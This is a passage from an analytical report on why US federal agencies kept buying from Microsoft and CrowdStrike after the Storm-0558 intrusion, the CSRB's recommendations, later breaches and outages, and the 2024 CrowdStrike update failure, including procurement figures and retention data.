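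By then the theory had spread. ITPro, for example, stated it as fact in the headline *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*.

Microsoft told the board early in the review that the errors were "not material". Smith similarly told Congress in June 2024 that, according to his staff, the change of theory gave customers nothing to act on, but he conceded that Microsoft should have updated the post again.

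The board objected because customers were using Microsoft's account to judge their own risk. A company that doesn't know how an attacker got in may not have closed the gap. Microsoft also said in its post that it had corrected the faults in its crash-dump process. An agency official deciding that winter whether to keep accepting the risk of Microsoft's email could reasonably have believed the theory and thought the company had found and fixed the cause.

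As of March 2024, Microsoft had not established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. Its investigators had 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. They found no sign of a break-in at the signing system. Microsoft's correction kept a version of the original theory as its leading hypothesis, that staff mistakes had let the key out of the secure area and the attackers had found it through the engineer's account. The board saw no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly. It also could not rule out that the attackers had taken other keys.

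### What the board recommended

The board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of the company's security culture, publish a plan with specific dates for reforms across all its products and hold senior managers accountable for carrying it out. It also asked them to consider giving security work priority over new cloud features until security had substantially improved.

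The board asked all cloud providers, including Microsoft, to adopt the controls described above or equivalents. It also asked them to stop charging extra for security logs and to keep those logs for at least six months. It recommended that they report suspected attacks by foreign governments even where no law requires it, correct factual errors promptly, and publicly disclose flaws in their services, including those that customers don't need to fix.

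Several other recommendations dealt with warning victims. Some people had mistaken Microsoft's notices for spam. Bacon was suspicious of an email telling him to change his password, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. He learned from the FBI a month later that someone had broken into his account. For the most serious cases, the board suggested a distinctive alert delivered through people's phones.

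The board's advice to the government was mostly about setting and checking standards. It found that federal security rules did not consistently require providers to handle signing keys soundly, and it asked NIST to update its catalogue of security controls. It recommended that CISA check every year which of the recommended practices the major providers followed and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It also recommended that FedRAMP re-examine its older approvals of widely used services and require free access to logs.

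None of the board's 25 recommendations told agencies to leave Microsoft, buy less from it or prepare an alternative. The closest was a proposal for FedRAMP to hold special reviews of approved services after especially serious incidents. The results would help determine whether a service kept its approval, but the board described the purpose of the reviews as improving the provider's security.

The board made no recommendation about how agencies should spread their purchases, but that does not amount to advice to stay with Microsoft. Mayorkas had asked it to study the intrusion and cloud identity systems, not purchasing. Still, the board consistently treated Microsoft's central position as a reason to demand better security from the company, and did not consider whether the government should make that position less central. It did say that the country needed a "large, vibrant, and diverse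 ecosystem" of secure cloud services.

### How Microsoft responded

Smith (2024), in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and apologised to those affected. He counted 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft and said the company was acting on all of them through a security programme launched in November 2023. Rob Joyce, a member of the board, was encouraged, writing in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that Microsoft had made a significant effort to deal with old technology and improve its basic security.

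Smith was less accommodating under questioning. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism of the company's practices. The board had concluded that Microsoft had drifted from a 2002 instruction by its founder, Bill Gates, to put security ahead of new features. Smith denied this when a congressman asked him about it, saying that Microsoft had hired so many security experts that other employees had come to leave security to them. His denial is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of everything in the board's report, although his explanation also describes a failure of culture.

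He and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, also disagreed about what it meant that State had found the intrusion first. Smith said that was how the system ought to work, because no single organisation can see everything. Thompson replied that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits.

Another member, Clay Higgins, told Smith that "there's no plan B". Smith later joked that about two thirds of the people sitting behind him were trying to sell one. According to Miller's transcript, when Smith was asked why the government should keep using Microsoft, he promised that the company would work harder than anyone else to earn the government's trust. He did not argue that Microsoft's products were safer than the alternatives.

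### The limits of the board's evidence and powers

Much of the board's account of events inside Microsoft came from Microsoft. The board said the company had cooperated fully, and the board clearly did not accept everything Microsoft told it. But no one, including Microsoft, had the logs that might have shown how the key left the company. Many of the report's footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized", so outsiders cannot check those claims.

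Smith complained to Congress that people working for Microsoft's competitors had seats on the board. Representative Seth Magaziner responded that those members had stepped aside from the Microsoft review. The board's list of participating members supports his response, since it includes no one from Google, Amazon or Oracle. The list includes senior officials from the Defense Department, CISA and the Office of Management and Budget, agencies that share responsibility for the federal government's technology choices.

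The board could not order Microsoft to change anything or tell agencies what to buy. Congress had not established it by statute, and Representative Andrew Garbarino noted at the hearing that it could obtain only the information companies chose to give it. Thompson said that if a company obstructed a future investigation, Congress would consider giving the board stronger powers. Smith said the next company the board asked might be less willing than Microsoft had been to share everything.

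## Did Microsoft lose government business after the board's report?

No large federal agency is publicly known to have dropped Microsoft after the board's April 2024 report. Two years later, the Defense Department signed a five-year agreement for Microsoft products worth an estimated $9.7 billion. Over the same period, Microsoft had further security failures and one of the longest outages in its history.

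| Date | Failures | Purchases and plans |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2024 | Microsoft discloses a Russian intrusion into its corporate email, and CISA issues Emergency Directive 24-02 | |
| Spring 2024 | | The Defense Department considers moving its staff to Microsoft's most expensive licence |
| July 2025 | ProPublica reveals that engineers in China support Defense Department cloud systems; attackers exploit SharePoint | |
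| September 2025 | | GSA announces discounts on Microsoft products for all agencies |
| May and June 2026 | | The Defense Department signs the $9.7 billion agreement, and the Air Force places a $1.44 billion order under it |
| November 2026 | Microsoft discloses the Entra Connect Health exposure; Exchange Online fails worldwide | |

### Security failures

In the Russian intrusion that the board had cited, the attackers stole Microsoft's correspondence with its customers. Ryan Triplette, who directs a lobby group on software licensing, writes in CyberScoop's *Microsoft’s software licensing playbook is a national security risk* that Microsoft first described the intrusion as limited and later admitted that it was far more extensive. In April 2024, CISA issued Emergency Directive 24-02, which ordered affected agencies to examine their stolen correspondence and replace any passwords or keys it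 contained, but CISA did not tell them to stop using Microsoft's email.

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered commands on the engineers' behalf but often lacked the skill to recognise a harmful one. The arrangement was a serious risk, but ProPublica did not report that any engineer had abused it. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

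Later that month, attackers exploited a critical flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, to break into US agencies, universities and energy companies. The attacks affected copies that customers ran on their own servers, but not Microsoft's cloud version. An agency could reasonably have concluded that it should move to the cloud version, which would make it depend on Microsoft even more.

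The 2026 exposure involved Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors the systems organisations use to manage their staff's logins. Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July, discovered it on 9 November and fixed it ten days later, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026). Attackers read customers' configuration details and the email addresses of their technical contacts, which could help them write convincing phishing messages. Microsoft said the flaw had not exposed passwords, login tokens or working keys. It hasn't disclosed how many customers the flaw affected, and Cybernews' *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (2026) mentions government only as one of several sectors the flaw could have reached.

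### The November 2026 outage

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online lost access to their mailboxes, and parts of Teams and other Microsoft services also failed. The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect that made the servers directing traffic to Exchange Online stop responding when planned maintenance, extra Teams traffic and peak North American demand coincided. The overload spread around the world because a mechanism that should have contained the problem also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

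Other companies had outages within days of Microsoft's, and a nationwide halt to flights stranded thousands of passengers. Officials found no sign of an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate incidents caused by maintenance upgrades (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages*).

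The outage stopped congressional staff from using Outlook during a busy session. Andrew Garbarino, by then chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, called it a reminder of the "concentration risk" of relying on a few providers, according to Maggie Miller's *Microsoft faces Washington scrutiny after global outage*. He asked Microsoft and CISA for more information but did not propose that agencies buy less from the company.

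Breaches and outages can give an agency reasons to make opposite choices. Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers got through the outage somewhat better, according to *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026). But the SharePoint attackers had targeted that kind of installation a year earlier. An agency that wants protection from both needs a second system it can switch to, and has to pay for it even when nothing is wrong.

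Agencies without a second system could do little in November but wait for Microsoft. FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook*, an opinion piece by a contributor to the government's guidance on buying AI, made this complaint and argued for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. It conceded that open code alone would not have prevented a failure on Microsoft's servers, but said more people could have looked for the cause.

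### What agencies bought

Soon after the board's report, the Defense Department was considering a plan to move its offices to E5, Microsoft's most expensive licence. E5 is the commercial counterpart of the G5 licence whose logs had helped the State Department notice Storm-0558. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt objected that the plan would deepen the department's dependence on Microsoft.

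E5 appealed to customers partly because of its security tools, so a vendor's security failure can lead to more sales. An agency that fears another intrusion can buy better detection from the company whose product let the intruders in. This may be sensible for each agency, because tools from the same vendor are usually easier to connect, but the agency then has more to replace if it ever wants to switch vendors.

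In September 2025, GSA announced an agreement that let any agency buy Microsoft's cloud services and Microsoft 365, its package of office software and email, at a discount. GSA estimated that agencies could save about $3 billion in the first year. Agencies with the G5 licence could also use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, free for up to a year. The agreement only offered these terms, and GSA's estimate doesn't show how much agencies went on to buy.

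The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made a firmer commitment in May 2026, when it chose the reseller Dell Federal Systems to supply Microsoft products to the department, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard. *Contracts for May 27, 2026* (Department of War, 2026) lists an estimated value of $9.69 billion. This is a forecast of orders rather than a payment to Dell, because the deal is a blanket purchase agreement, which sets the terms under which offices place their own orders.

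Press accounts disagree about a second figure, $422 million a year. Cook (2026), in *Microsoft outage comes after Pentagon signed $9.7b software deal*, reported that the department would spend this amount on Microsoft services. The Department of War's own announcement, *War Department Signs $9.7B Technology Deal With Dell for Microsoft Services*, describes it as the amount the department expects to save. Bloomberg Law's *Dell Wins $9.7 Billion Defense Deal to Streamline Software Buys* (2026) also describes it as a saving.

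The department's account is consistent with the size of the agreement. Spending $422 million a year would total only $2.1 billion over five years, but the agreement is worth $9.69 billion, or about $1.9 billion a year. If both official figures are right, the $422 million saving is a little under a fifth of what the department would otherwise have paid each year.

The saving is still a forecast. The department expects it to come from replacing dozens of separate contracts with one, but its announcement doesn't include the total cost of the earlier contracts. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the agreement was not new funding, and TechRadar describes it as a consolidation of existing budgets. The department would therefore probably have spent much of the $9.7 billion on Microsoft anyway.

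Davies also presented the agreement as good for security. In the Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), she said the armed forces needed "the most secure solutions the commercial sector can produce". The announcement promises common settings across the services and easier sharing of information, but does not mention Storm-0558, the Russian intrusion or the engineers in China. Common settings can make a large network easier to defend, but they can also expose every service to the same flaw.

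Dell beat several competitors, all of them bidding to sell Microsoft's products. The official notice describes the agreement as designed around the department's "existing reliance on Microsoft products". Competition between resellers can reduce the price of Microsoft's software, but it doesn't test whether another company's software would be safer or cheaper.

Minburn Technology Group, a reseller that lost the Navy's competition, sued. It alleged that Dell had not shown it could supply everything the Navy had asked for, and that the Navy had not disclosed until after the award decision that it was requiring the exclusive use of Microsoft products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dell Lacked Eligibility for $11 Billion Cloud Award, Says Suit* (2026). Minburn valued the award at $11.4 billion in its complaint, well above the official estimate. Even if the court accepted all of Minburn's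 claims, the likely beneficiary would be another seller of Microsoft licences.

*Department of War taps Oracle for software deal worth nearly $7B* (Compton and Taylor, 2026) reports that the department signed the same kind of agreement for Oracle's software in July 2026, worth nearly $7 billion and lasting up to ten years. The department expected to save at least $441 million by consolidating its licences, as it had with Microsoft. The size of the Microsoft agreement therefore reflects a general policy of buying in bulk as well as the department's dependence on one company.

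### Spending that goes through resellers

Microsoft's government business can look much smaller than it is when agencies buy its software through resellers, which also make SolarWinds' federal sales hard to trace. USASpending, the government's public spending database, lists payments under the company that receives them, so a search for payments to Microsoft can miss Microsoft licences bought from Dell.

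In May 2026 the Coast Guard placed an order for Microsoft software licences with a ceiling of $194 million, but Govly's *Enterprise-Wide Microsoft Licensing Call Order to Dell Federal Systems* (2026) lists Dell as the recipient. Finding such orders means searching their descriptions for Microsoft's products, and some descriptions are too vague to identify them.

Windows Report's *The US Government doesn't sanction Microsoft for its security failures*, an undated article on a technology news site, used USASpending to put the government's direct payments to Microsoft in 2023 at $498.5 million. The Defense Department's agreement with Dell averages nearly four times as much a year. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and one is a forecast, but the difference is large enough to make direct payments a poor measure of federal dependence on Microsoft.

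Contract values can also overstate Microsoft's government business. In June 2026, the Air Force ordered $1.44 billion of Microsoft licences from Dell without considering other suppliers, according to *Dell Secures $1.4B USAF Contract for Microsoft 365 Renewal* (Bennet, 2026). AFCEA's *Air Force Awards Contract to Dell Federal Systems* shows that the order carries the same agreement number as the $9.7 billion deal, so adding the two would count the Air Force's licences twice. The Air Force also committed only about $209 million of the $1.44 billion when it made the award.

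### What Microsoft promised to change

In November 2023, Microsoft launched a security programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce describes its priorities as stronger protection for identities and credentials, faster patching and better detection of threats. In May 2024, a month after the board published its report, Microsoft expanded the programme and said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security.

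In June 2024, Brad Smith told the House Homeland Security Committee that cybersecurity would now determine one third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus. This partly met the board's request that Microsoft hold its senior managers accountable, though Microsoft's own directors would judge each executive's performance.

Smith also told the hearing that government customers stayed because they "don't want to switch" and wanted Microsoft to "get it right". Triplette replied that agencies had no real choice, because Microsoft sells its office software in ever larger bundles, limits connections to other companies' products and restricts the use of its licences on rival clouds. The purchases of 2026 fit both explanations. Smith had an obvious reason to describe his customers as willing, and Triplette's organisation exists to campaign against restrictive licensing.

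Microsoft's progress reports cover the two faults that let Storm-0558 into government email. In September 2024, the company said its consumer and business identity systems now kept their signing keys in dedicated secure hardware and replaced them automatically. In April 2025, it said one standard piece of code checked 90 percent of the business login tokens used by its own applications. That should stop a team from accidentally leaving out a check, as the Exchange Online developers had. Microsoft also said five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress, which left 12 further behind.

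These changes are well chosen, but Microsoft produced the figures itself, and its customers have little way to confirm them. Jon Clay, an executive at the security company Trend Micro, argued that Microsoft should provide evidence of its improvements, according to Windows Report.

The most favourable outside judgement was Joyce's praise for Microsoft's effort to improve its security. He also criticised the company, describing its decisions to give security a low priority as a root cause of the Storm-0558 intrusion. But he was writing in April 2024, five months after the programme began, when it was too early to judge the results.

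The Entra Connect Health exposure is a small outside test of those results, and not an encouraging one. Microsoft took more than three months to find the flaw and another ten days to fix it. The board had recommended public disclosure, but Microsoft notified affected customers directly. An administrator who received the notice wrote on Reddit that "there's no public advisory or CVE yet" (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws). Microsoft may have published one later. The flaw was far less serious than the one Storm-0558 exploited, because it did not let attackers open mailboxes.

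Microsoft's managers were also dissatisfied with the speed of its fixes. After the November outage, Jason Henderson, who runs the core services of Microsoft 365, set a goal of getting urgent security fixes from detection to worldwide deployment within an hour. He acknowledged that the company was not yet meeting it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which relays Reuters' account of internal memos. One urgent fix, unrelated to the outage, had taken five or six days to reach every server. The one-hour goal is very demanding, and it is also risky because a faulty fix would reach everyone just as quickly.

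Wyden was far harsher about Microsoft's record than Joyce was. In September 2025 he asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for "gross cybersecurity negligence", according to ITPro's *US Senator calls for Microsoft FTC probe over ‘gross cybersecurity negligence’*. He cited the SharePoint flaw and a 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a health care provider. The Ascension attackers exploited RC4, a 1980s encryption method that Microsoft's software still supported by default despite more than a decade of expert warnings.

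Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1 percent of its traffic and that switching it off completely would break many customers' systems. It planned to disable RC4 by default in some products from early 2026. The low share of traffic is not very reassuring, because an attacker can choose the weak method even if almost nobody else does. Microsoft's point about broken systems is stronger. When customers have depended on a vendor for a long time, their old systems can make it hard for the vendor to remove an insecure feature.

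Triplette went further than Wyden and argued that Microsoft's security failures were symptoms of its licensing practices. The argument is convincing about why customers find it hard to leave but much weaker about what caused the failures, because Triplette doesn't explain how different licence terms would have prevented the SharePoint flaw or kept engineers in China away from military systems.

### Did federal reliance grow?

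Federal reliance on Microsoft at least held steady between April 2024 and late 2026. The evidence is strongest for the Defense Department, which renewed its agreement for five years, with Microsoft's existing products as the stated starting point. The evidence is weaker for civilian agencies. GSA's discounts gave them a reason to stay with Microsoft, but the government doesn't publish how many agencies accepted the discounts or how many staff use Microsoft's email each year.

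Reliance on Microsoft probably grew somewhat, at least in the Defense Department. The official notice for the Dell agreement refers to a "growing need for cloud and hybrid capabilities", and Davies expected to use Microsoft's services for AI and data analysis as well. The $9.7 billion figure does not show growth, because it combines older contracts whose total value the department has not published. To measure growth, researchers would need several years of orders from every reseller and would have to separate price rises from purchases of additional products.

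These purchases also came before the November 2026 outage, so they can't show how agencies reacted to it. Some analysts doubted that such incidents would drive customers to Microsoft's rivals, because its tools are costly to replace. The Air Force's licences run until the end of April 2029, and an agency's decision to leave because of the outage might not appear in the contract records for years.

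## Did the July 2024 outage cost CrowdStrike its government customers?

On 19 July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in federal agencies. Most of the company's customers appear to have stayed, and its sales growth had picked up again by summer 2025. There is much less evidence about government customers, but nothing public indicates that agencies left in large numbers.

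### How a security update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, uses a program on each computer, called a sensor, to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, and customers can stay one or two versions behind so that others find the faults first. It also sends small data files describing newly discovered attack techniques. Before the outage, it did not release these files in stages or let customers delay them in the same way. An agency that had chosen an older version of the sensor could therefore still receive the faulty file within minutes.

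CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the sensor released in February 2024. That version included a new template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's engineers fill in a template's fields to describe a particular attack. This template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

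The mismatch did no harm at first because the engineers had put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never tried to read a 21st value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the four rules it released in March and April all used the wildcard.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific entry in the 21st field. The company's checking software approved that rule because it compared the rule with the form, which had 21 fields, rather than with the 20 values the sensor supplied.

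On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory past the end of the list, an error known as an out-of-bounds read. Checking the list's length first would have prevented this, but the sensor didn't do so.

If an ordinary program makes this kind of error, Windows closes the program and everything else keeps running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls the computer's memory and hardware. When code in the kernel fails, Windows stops the whole computer, because continuing could corrupt data.

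CrowdStrike had good reasons to run Falcon in the kernel. A security product running there can detect programs starting and files changing, and can block an attack as it happens. Falcon's kernel software also loads early during startup so that it can catch malware that does the same.

Each new version of the sensor goes through a Microsoft certification programme, but the tests use the data files that exist at the time, so certifying the February version could not have revealed a fault that appeared only with a file written in July.

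### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in Washington, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that were off or offline throughout that period were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines. The timing probably protected many office computers in the capital, but not systems that have to run all night, such as those used by hospitals and emergency dispatchers.

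Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had. The sensor had saved the file to disk and could load it again when the computer restarted, crashing Windows before the corrected version arrived.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), most customers could restart their devices and receive the correction automatically. Recovery was much slower for others. According to CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), Microsoft had released a tool by 21 July that started a crashed computer from a USB drive and repaired it, but someone had to plug the drive into each machine.

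By the evening of 29 July, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been the week before the outage, and it normally varied by about 1 percent from week to week. CrowdStrike gave this figure to show the progress of repairs, but it is also early evidence that not many customers reacted by deleting Falcon, because deleted sensors would not have come back online.

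### Who felt the outage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) stressed that the failure "was not a Microsoft incident". Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft*. The disruption was disproportionately large, probably because CrowdStrike had sold mainly to large organisations, whose computers many other people rely on.

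The outage grounded flights and interrupted hospital care, and GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) calls it potentially one of the largest in history. Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) also lists government agencies and public safety systems among those disrupted. Some federal agencies temporarily lost access to data, according to a U.S. House hearing transcript. The total of 8.5 million affected computers does not show how many belonged to the government, so it is a poor guide to how much reason agencies had to leave CrowdStrike.

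CrowdStrike's own costs were modest for a company of its size. It recorded $75.4 million in expenses related to the outage in the six months to July 2025, about 3 percent of its revenue in that period. In the quarter to July 2026, it recovered $14.5 million more than it spent, according to CrowdStrike (2026). These sums include legal fees, repairs and insurance claims, but not what the outage cost its customers.

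CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* describes proposed class actions over flights disrupted by the outage. In January 2026, a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit over the outage, and the plaintiffs did not appeal.

### How Washington responded

CISA did not issue an emergency directive. It published a running alert that pointed organisations to repair instructions from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and passed on a list of websites impersonating CrowdStrike that criminals could use to spread malware. It is doubtful whether CISA's emergency powers cover a vendor's accident. A directive would also have added little, because CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file before Washington's working day began and agencies already had reason to repair computers that wouldn't start.

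The House held a hearing on the failure in September 2024. The opening statement attributed the outage to a faulty update rather than an attack, and called CrowdStrike's updates "essential for addressing vulnerabilities" and detecting threats. Both points were accurate, which made the problem awkward for Congress, because telling agencies to distrust or delay every update would leave them more exposed to attackers.

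GAO paid more attention to the agencies. According to MeriTalk, GAO said the outage, though caused by human error, had exposed weaknesses similar to those in the SolarWinds case. In both cases, customers' computers accepted a harmful update from a trusted supplier. GAO's *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates* cites an earlier review of 23 agencies, which found that few had adopted its seven recommended practices for managing supply-chain risks.

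GAO also identified testing and contingency planning as weak points. An agency can't realistically examine every data file a security company sends, especially when the files are meant to arrive within minutes, but it can prepare to work without its computers for a day. That preparation would help in any outage, regardless of the vendor.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault quickly. It added the missing length check to the sensor's code on 25 July and planned to deliver it to all affected versions by 9 August. It also corrected the number of values the sensor supplied and began testing every field in its templates with specific entries instead of wildcards.

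CrowdStrike's changes to how it releases data files matter more, because they limit the damage from faults nobody has thought of. The company now sends a new file to a small group of computers first, watches for crashes and other problems, and then releases it to increasingly larger groups. If something goes wrong, it can withdraw the file before most customers have received it. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

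An agency that waits a day for others to test a file also waits a day for protection against the attack the file describes. Microsoft's one-hour goal for urgent fixes involves the same conflict between speed and caution. An agency can reasonably delay updates on an emergency dispatch system while accepting them immediately on office laptops.

CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code and commissioned a separate review of its quality controls. The company's own account of the reforms is detailed enough for an expert to judge whether they address the fault, but it is not independent.

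A more fundamental remedy would be to move security software out of the kernel, so that a similar error would crash the sensor but leave Windows running. To do this, security companies need Windows to let ordinary programs see and block suspicious activity as well as kernel software can. In August 2024, CrowdStrike said Microsoft was adding this support and that CrowdStrike would use each new feature as it became available. But it warned that "significant work remains" before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver for at least some of its functions.

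Moving their software out of the kernel would also make security companies more dependent on Microsoft, which sells a competing product, Defender. A faulty update could still do harm. If it crashed the sensor but not Windows, staff could keep working, but their computers would have lost some protection.

### Did customers leave?

After the outage, CrowdStrike offered its customers "Customer Commitment Packages", which included temporary discounts, free trials of additional products and free help from its specialists. Customers mostly chose the free trials, according to the investor newsletter Stock Market Nerd. That suited CrowdStrike, because customers who liked the extra products could sign larger contracts when the trials ended.

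The packages also steered customers towards Falcon Flex, a subscription in which they commit to a total spend and add products as they need them. Executives told analysts in December 2025 that this had worked, according to StatementDog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc (CRWD) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. Accounts using Flex provided about 27 percent of CrowdStrike's recurring revenue in October 2025 and 39 percent nine months later.

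The compensation for the outage therefore probably made some customers more dependent on CrowdStrike, much as Microsoft's free security upgrade had done with agencies.

Stock Market Nerd noted that the concessions were temporarily reducing CrowdStrike's growth and profit margins, but CrowdStrike (2025) reported in August of that year that growth had picked up a quarter earlier than it expected. The table shows annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the company's subscriptions. The January 2026 figure comes from Market Inference's *CrowdStrike's Fiscal 2026 ARR Hits $5.3B* (2026), the October 2026 figure from RTTNews' *CrowdStrike Turns To Profit In Q3, Lifts FY27 View, To Buy Zscaler* (2026), and the rest from CrowdStrike's own announcements.

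| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | $4.66 billion | 20% |
| 31 October 2025 | $4.92 billion | 23% |
| 31 January 2026 | $5.3 billion | 24% |
| 30 April 2026 | $5.51 billion | 24% |
| 31 July 2026 | $5.84 billion | 25% |
| 31 October 2026 | $6.26 billion | 27% |

CrowdStrike gained more business than it lost even in the first full quarter after the outage. CrowdStrike (2025) said it added $265 million of recurring revenue between August and October 2025, 73 percent more than in the same months of 2024, which implies that it added about $153 million in the earlier quarter. The percentage increase is large partly because the quarter after the outage was weak.

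Growth alone can't show how many customers left, because new customers can replace them. Retention rates are more useful. CrowdStrike's net retention rate was 115 percent at the end of January 2026, according to Market Inference, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together paying 15 percent more. The rate can exceed 100 percent even when some customers leave. If 10 of 100 customers who paid the same amount left and the other 90 increased their spending by 28 percent, the rate would still be about 115 percent.

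Gross retention avoids this problem because it leaves out the extra spending and counts only what the company loses. CrowdStrike said in August 2026 that its gross and net rates had both risen, but its announcement did not give either percentage. The figures and the sensors that came back online within ten days of the outage suggest that few customers left, but they don't show exactly how many.

The growth in 2026 may also have had little to do with customers forgiving the company. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, credited the "Mythos moment", named after an AI model from Anthropic, with persuading businesses that adopting AI required better security. A customer worried about new attacks has more reason to keep its existing protection, whatever it thinks of the vendor.

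### What the figures show about government

All of these figures combine federal agencies with private companies and foreign customers. CrowdStrike reported more than 88,000 customer organisations, including governments, in its annual report for the year to January 2026. Federal agencies could have left at a higher rate than other customers without much effect on the total. CrowdStrike's quarterly announcements don't include the kind of comparison between federal and commercial renewals that SolarWinds' executives gave.

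The best direct evidence is that CrowdStrike kept obtaining security approvals for products aimed at government. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in June that Falcon for XIoT, which protects industrial equipment and other connected devices, had received FedRAMP's High authorization, which covers systems where a security failure could cause severe harm. It also introduced an AI assistant and another security tool for government customers at the same level. The outage did not shut the company out of the approval process, and it evidently expected agencies to keep buying. But FedRAMP approval only makes a product easier for agencies to use, and doesn't show that any bought it.

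CrowdStrike may have lost a federal customer to its competitor SentinelOne, which signed a deal worth at least $10 million with a large federal agency in the quarter to October 2026, according to MarketBeat's *SentinelOne Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The report does not name the agency or say whether it had been using CrowdStrike. SentinelOne's recurring revenue grew by 21 percent over the year, to $1.276 billion, which was about a fifth of CrowdStrike's, and it was growing more slowly. Customers as a whole were therefore not leaving CrowdStrike for SentinelOne, though a few agencies could have done so.

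Most agencies that used Falcon before the outage probably still use it, but this is inferred mainly from how CrowdStrike's customers in general behaved. Contract records could help settle the question, but CrowdStrike also sells through resellers and on multi-year subscriptions, so its federal sales are as hard to trace as those of SolarWinds and Microsoft.

### Why staying was easier to defend

Agencies had better information about the outage than about either of the espionage cases. CrowdStrike's customers could see the damage at once, whereas the SolarWinds attackers spent months inside government networks before anyone noticed. CrowdStrike published its full technical explanation 18 days after the outage, and customers could check part of it against error records from their crashed computers and Microsoft's published analysis. Months after the Storm-0558 attack, Microsoft still could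 not explain how the attackers had obtained Microsoft's signing key.

Agencies could also confirm the repair more easily. Unlike Orion's backdoor, CrowdStrike's faulty file had not given intruders access, so an agency only had to check that each computer was running normally with the corrected file.

Removing Falcon without a replacement ready could have been more dangerous than keeping it, because attackers were already trying to exploit the confusion. Changing vendors might not have removed the risk of another crash, because Windows security products commonly use kernel drivers.

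The case against CrowdStrike was still substantial. Its software could stop a customer's entire network, but it lacked a basic check on the length of a list, and the company released new files without first testing them on a small group of computers. An agency could reasonably ask what other precautions the company had missed. For an emergency dispatch centre, an hour without computers may also matter more than the theft of some unclassified email.

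The Congressional Research Service's *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (2024) warned that failures can spread more widely when organisations depend on a limited number of technology providers. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, another large security company, for about $43.9 billion, which would leave an agency that uses both with one fewer vendor. An agency could run different security products on different groups of computers so that one bad update wouldn't stop them all, but its staff would have to learn and maintain each one.

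## What would leaving a vendor have cost?

Officials at some federal agencies said it would be "cost prohibitive" to move to another cloud provider, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024). They may have been right, but GAO gives no estimate of what a move would cost, and agencies couldn't tell GAO how much extra they were paying because of restrictive software licences.

### Moving the work

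The officials' agencies had configured software to work with one provider's services and would have had to redo that work for the next one. The officials did not blame any explicit contract term.

Switching vendors costs an agency money even if the new vendor gives its product away. Staff have to move the data, rebuild the connections between systems and learn the new product, usually while keeping the old one running. Most of these costs come early and out of the agency's own budget. If the switch prevents a breach, the agency will find it hard to show that benefit to the people who control its budget.

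Products that work well together make leaving even harder. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that the company's bundles replace a "patchwork of solutions" and close security gaps. But replacing one tool can break its connections to the others.

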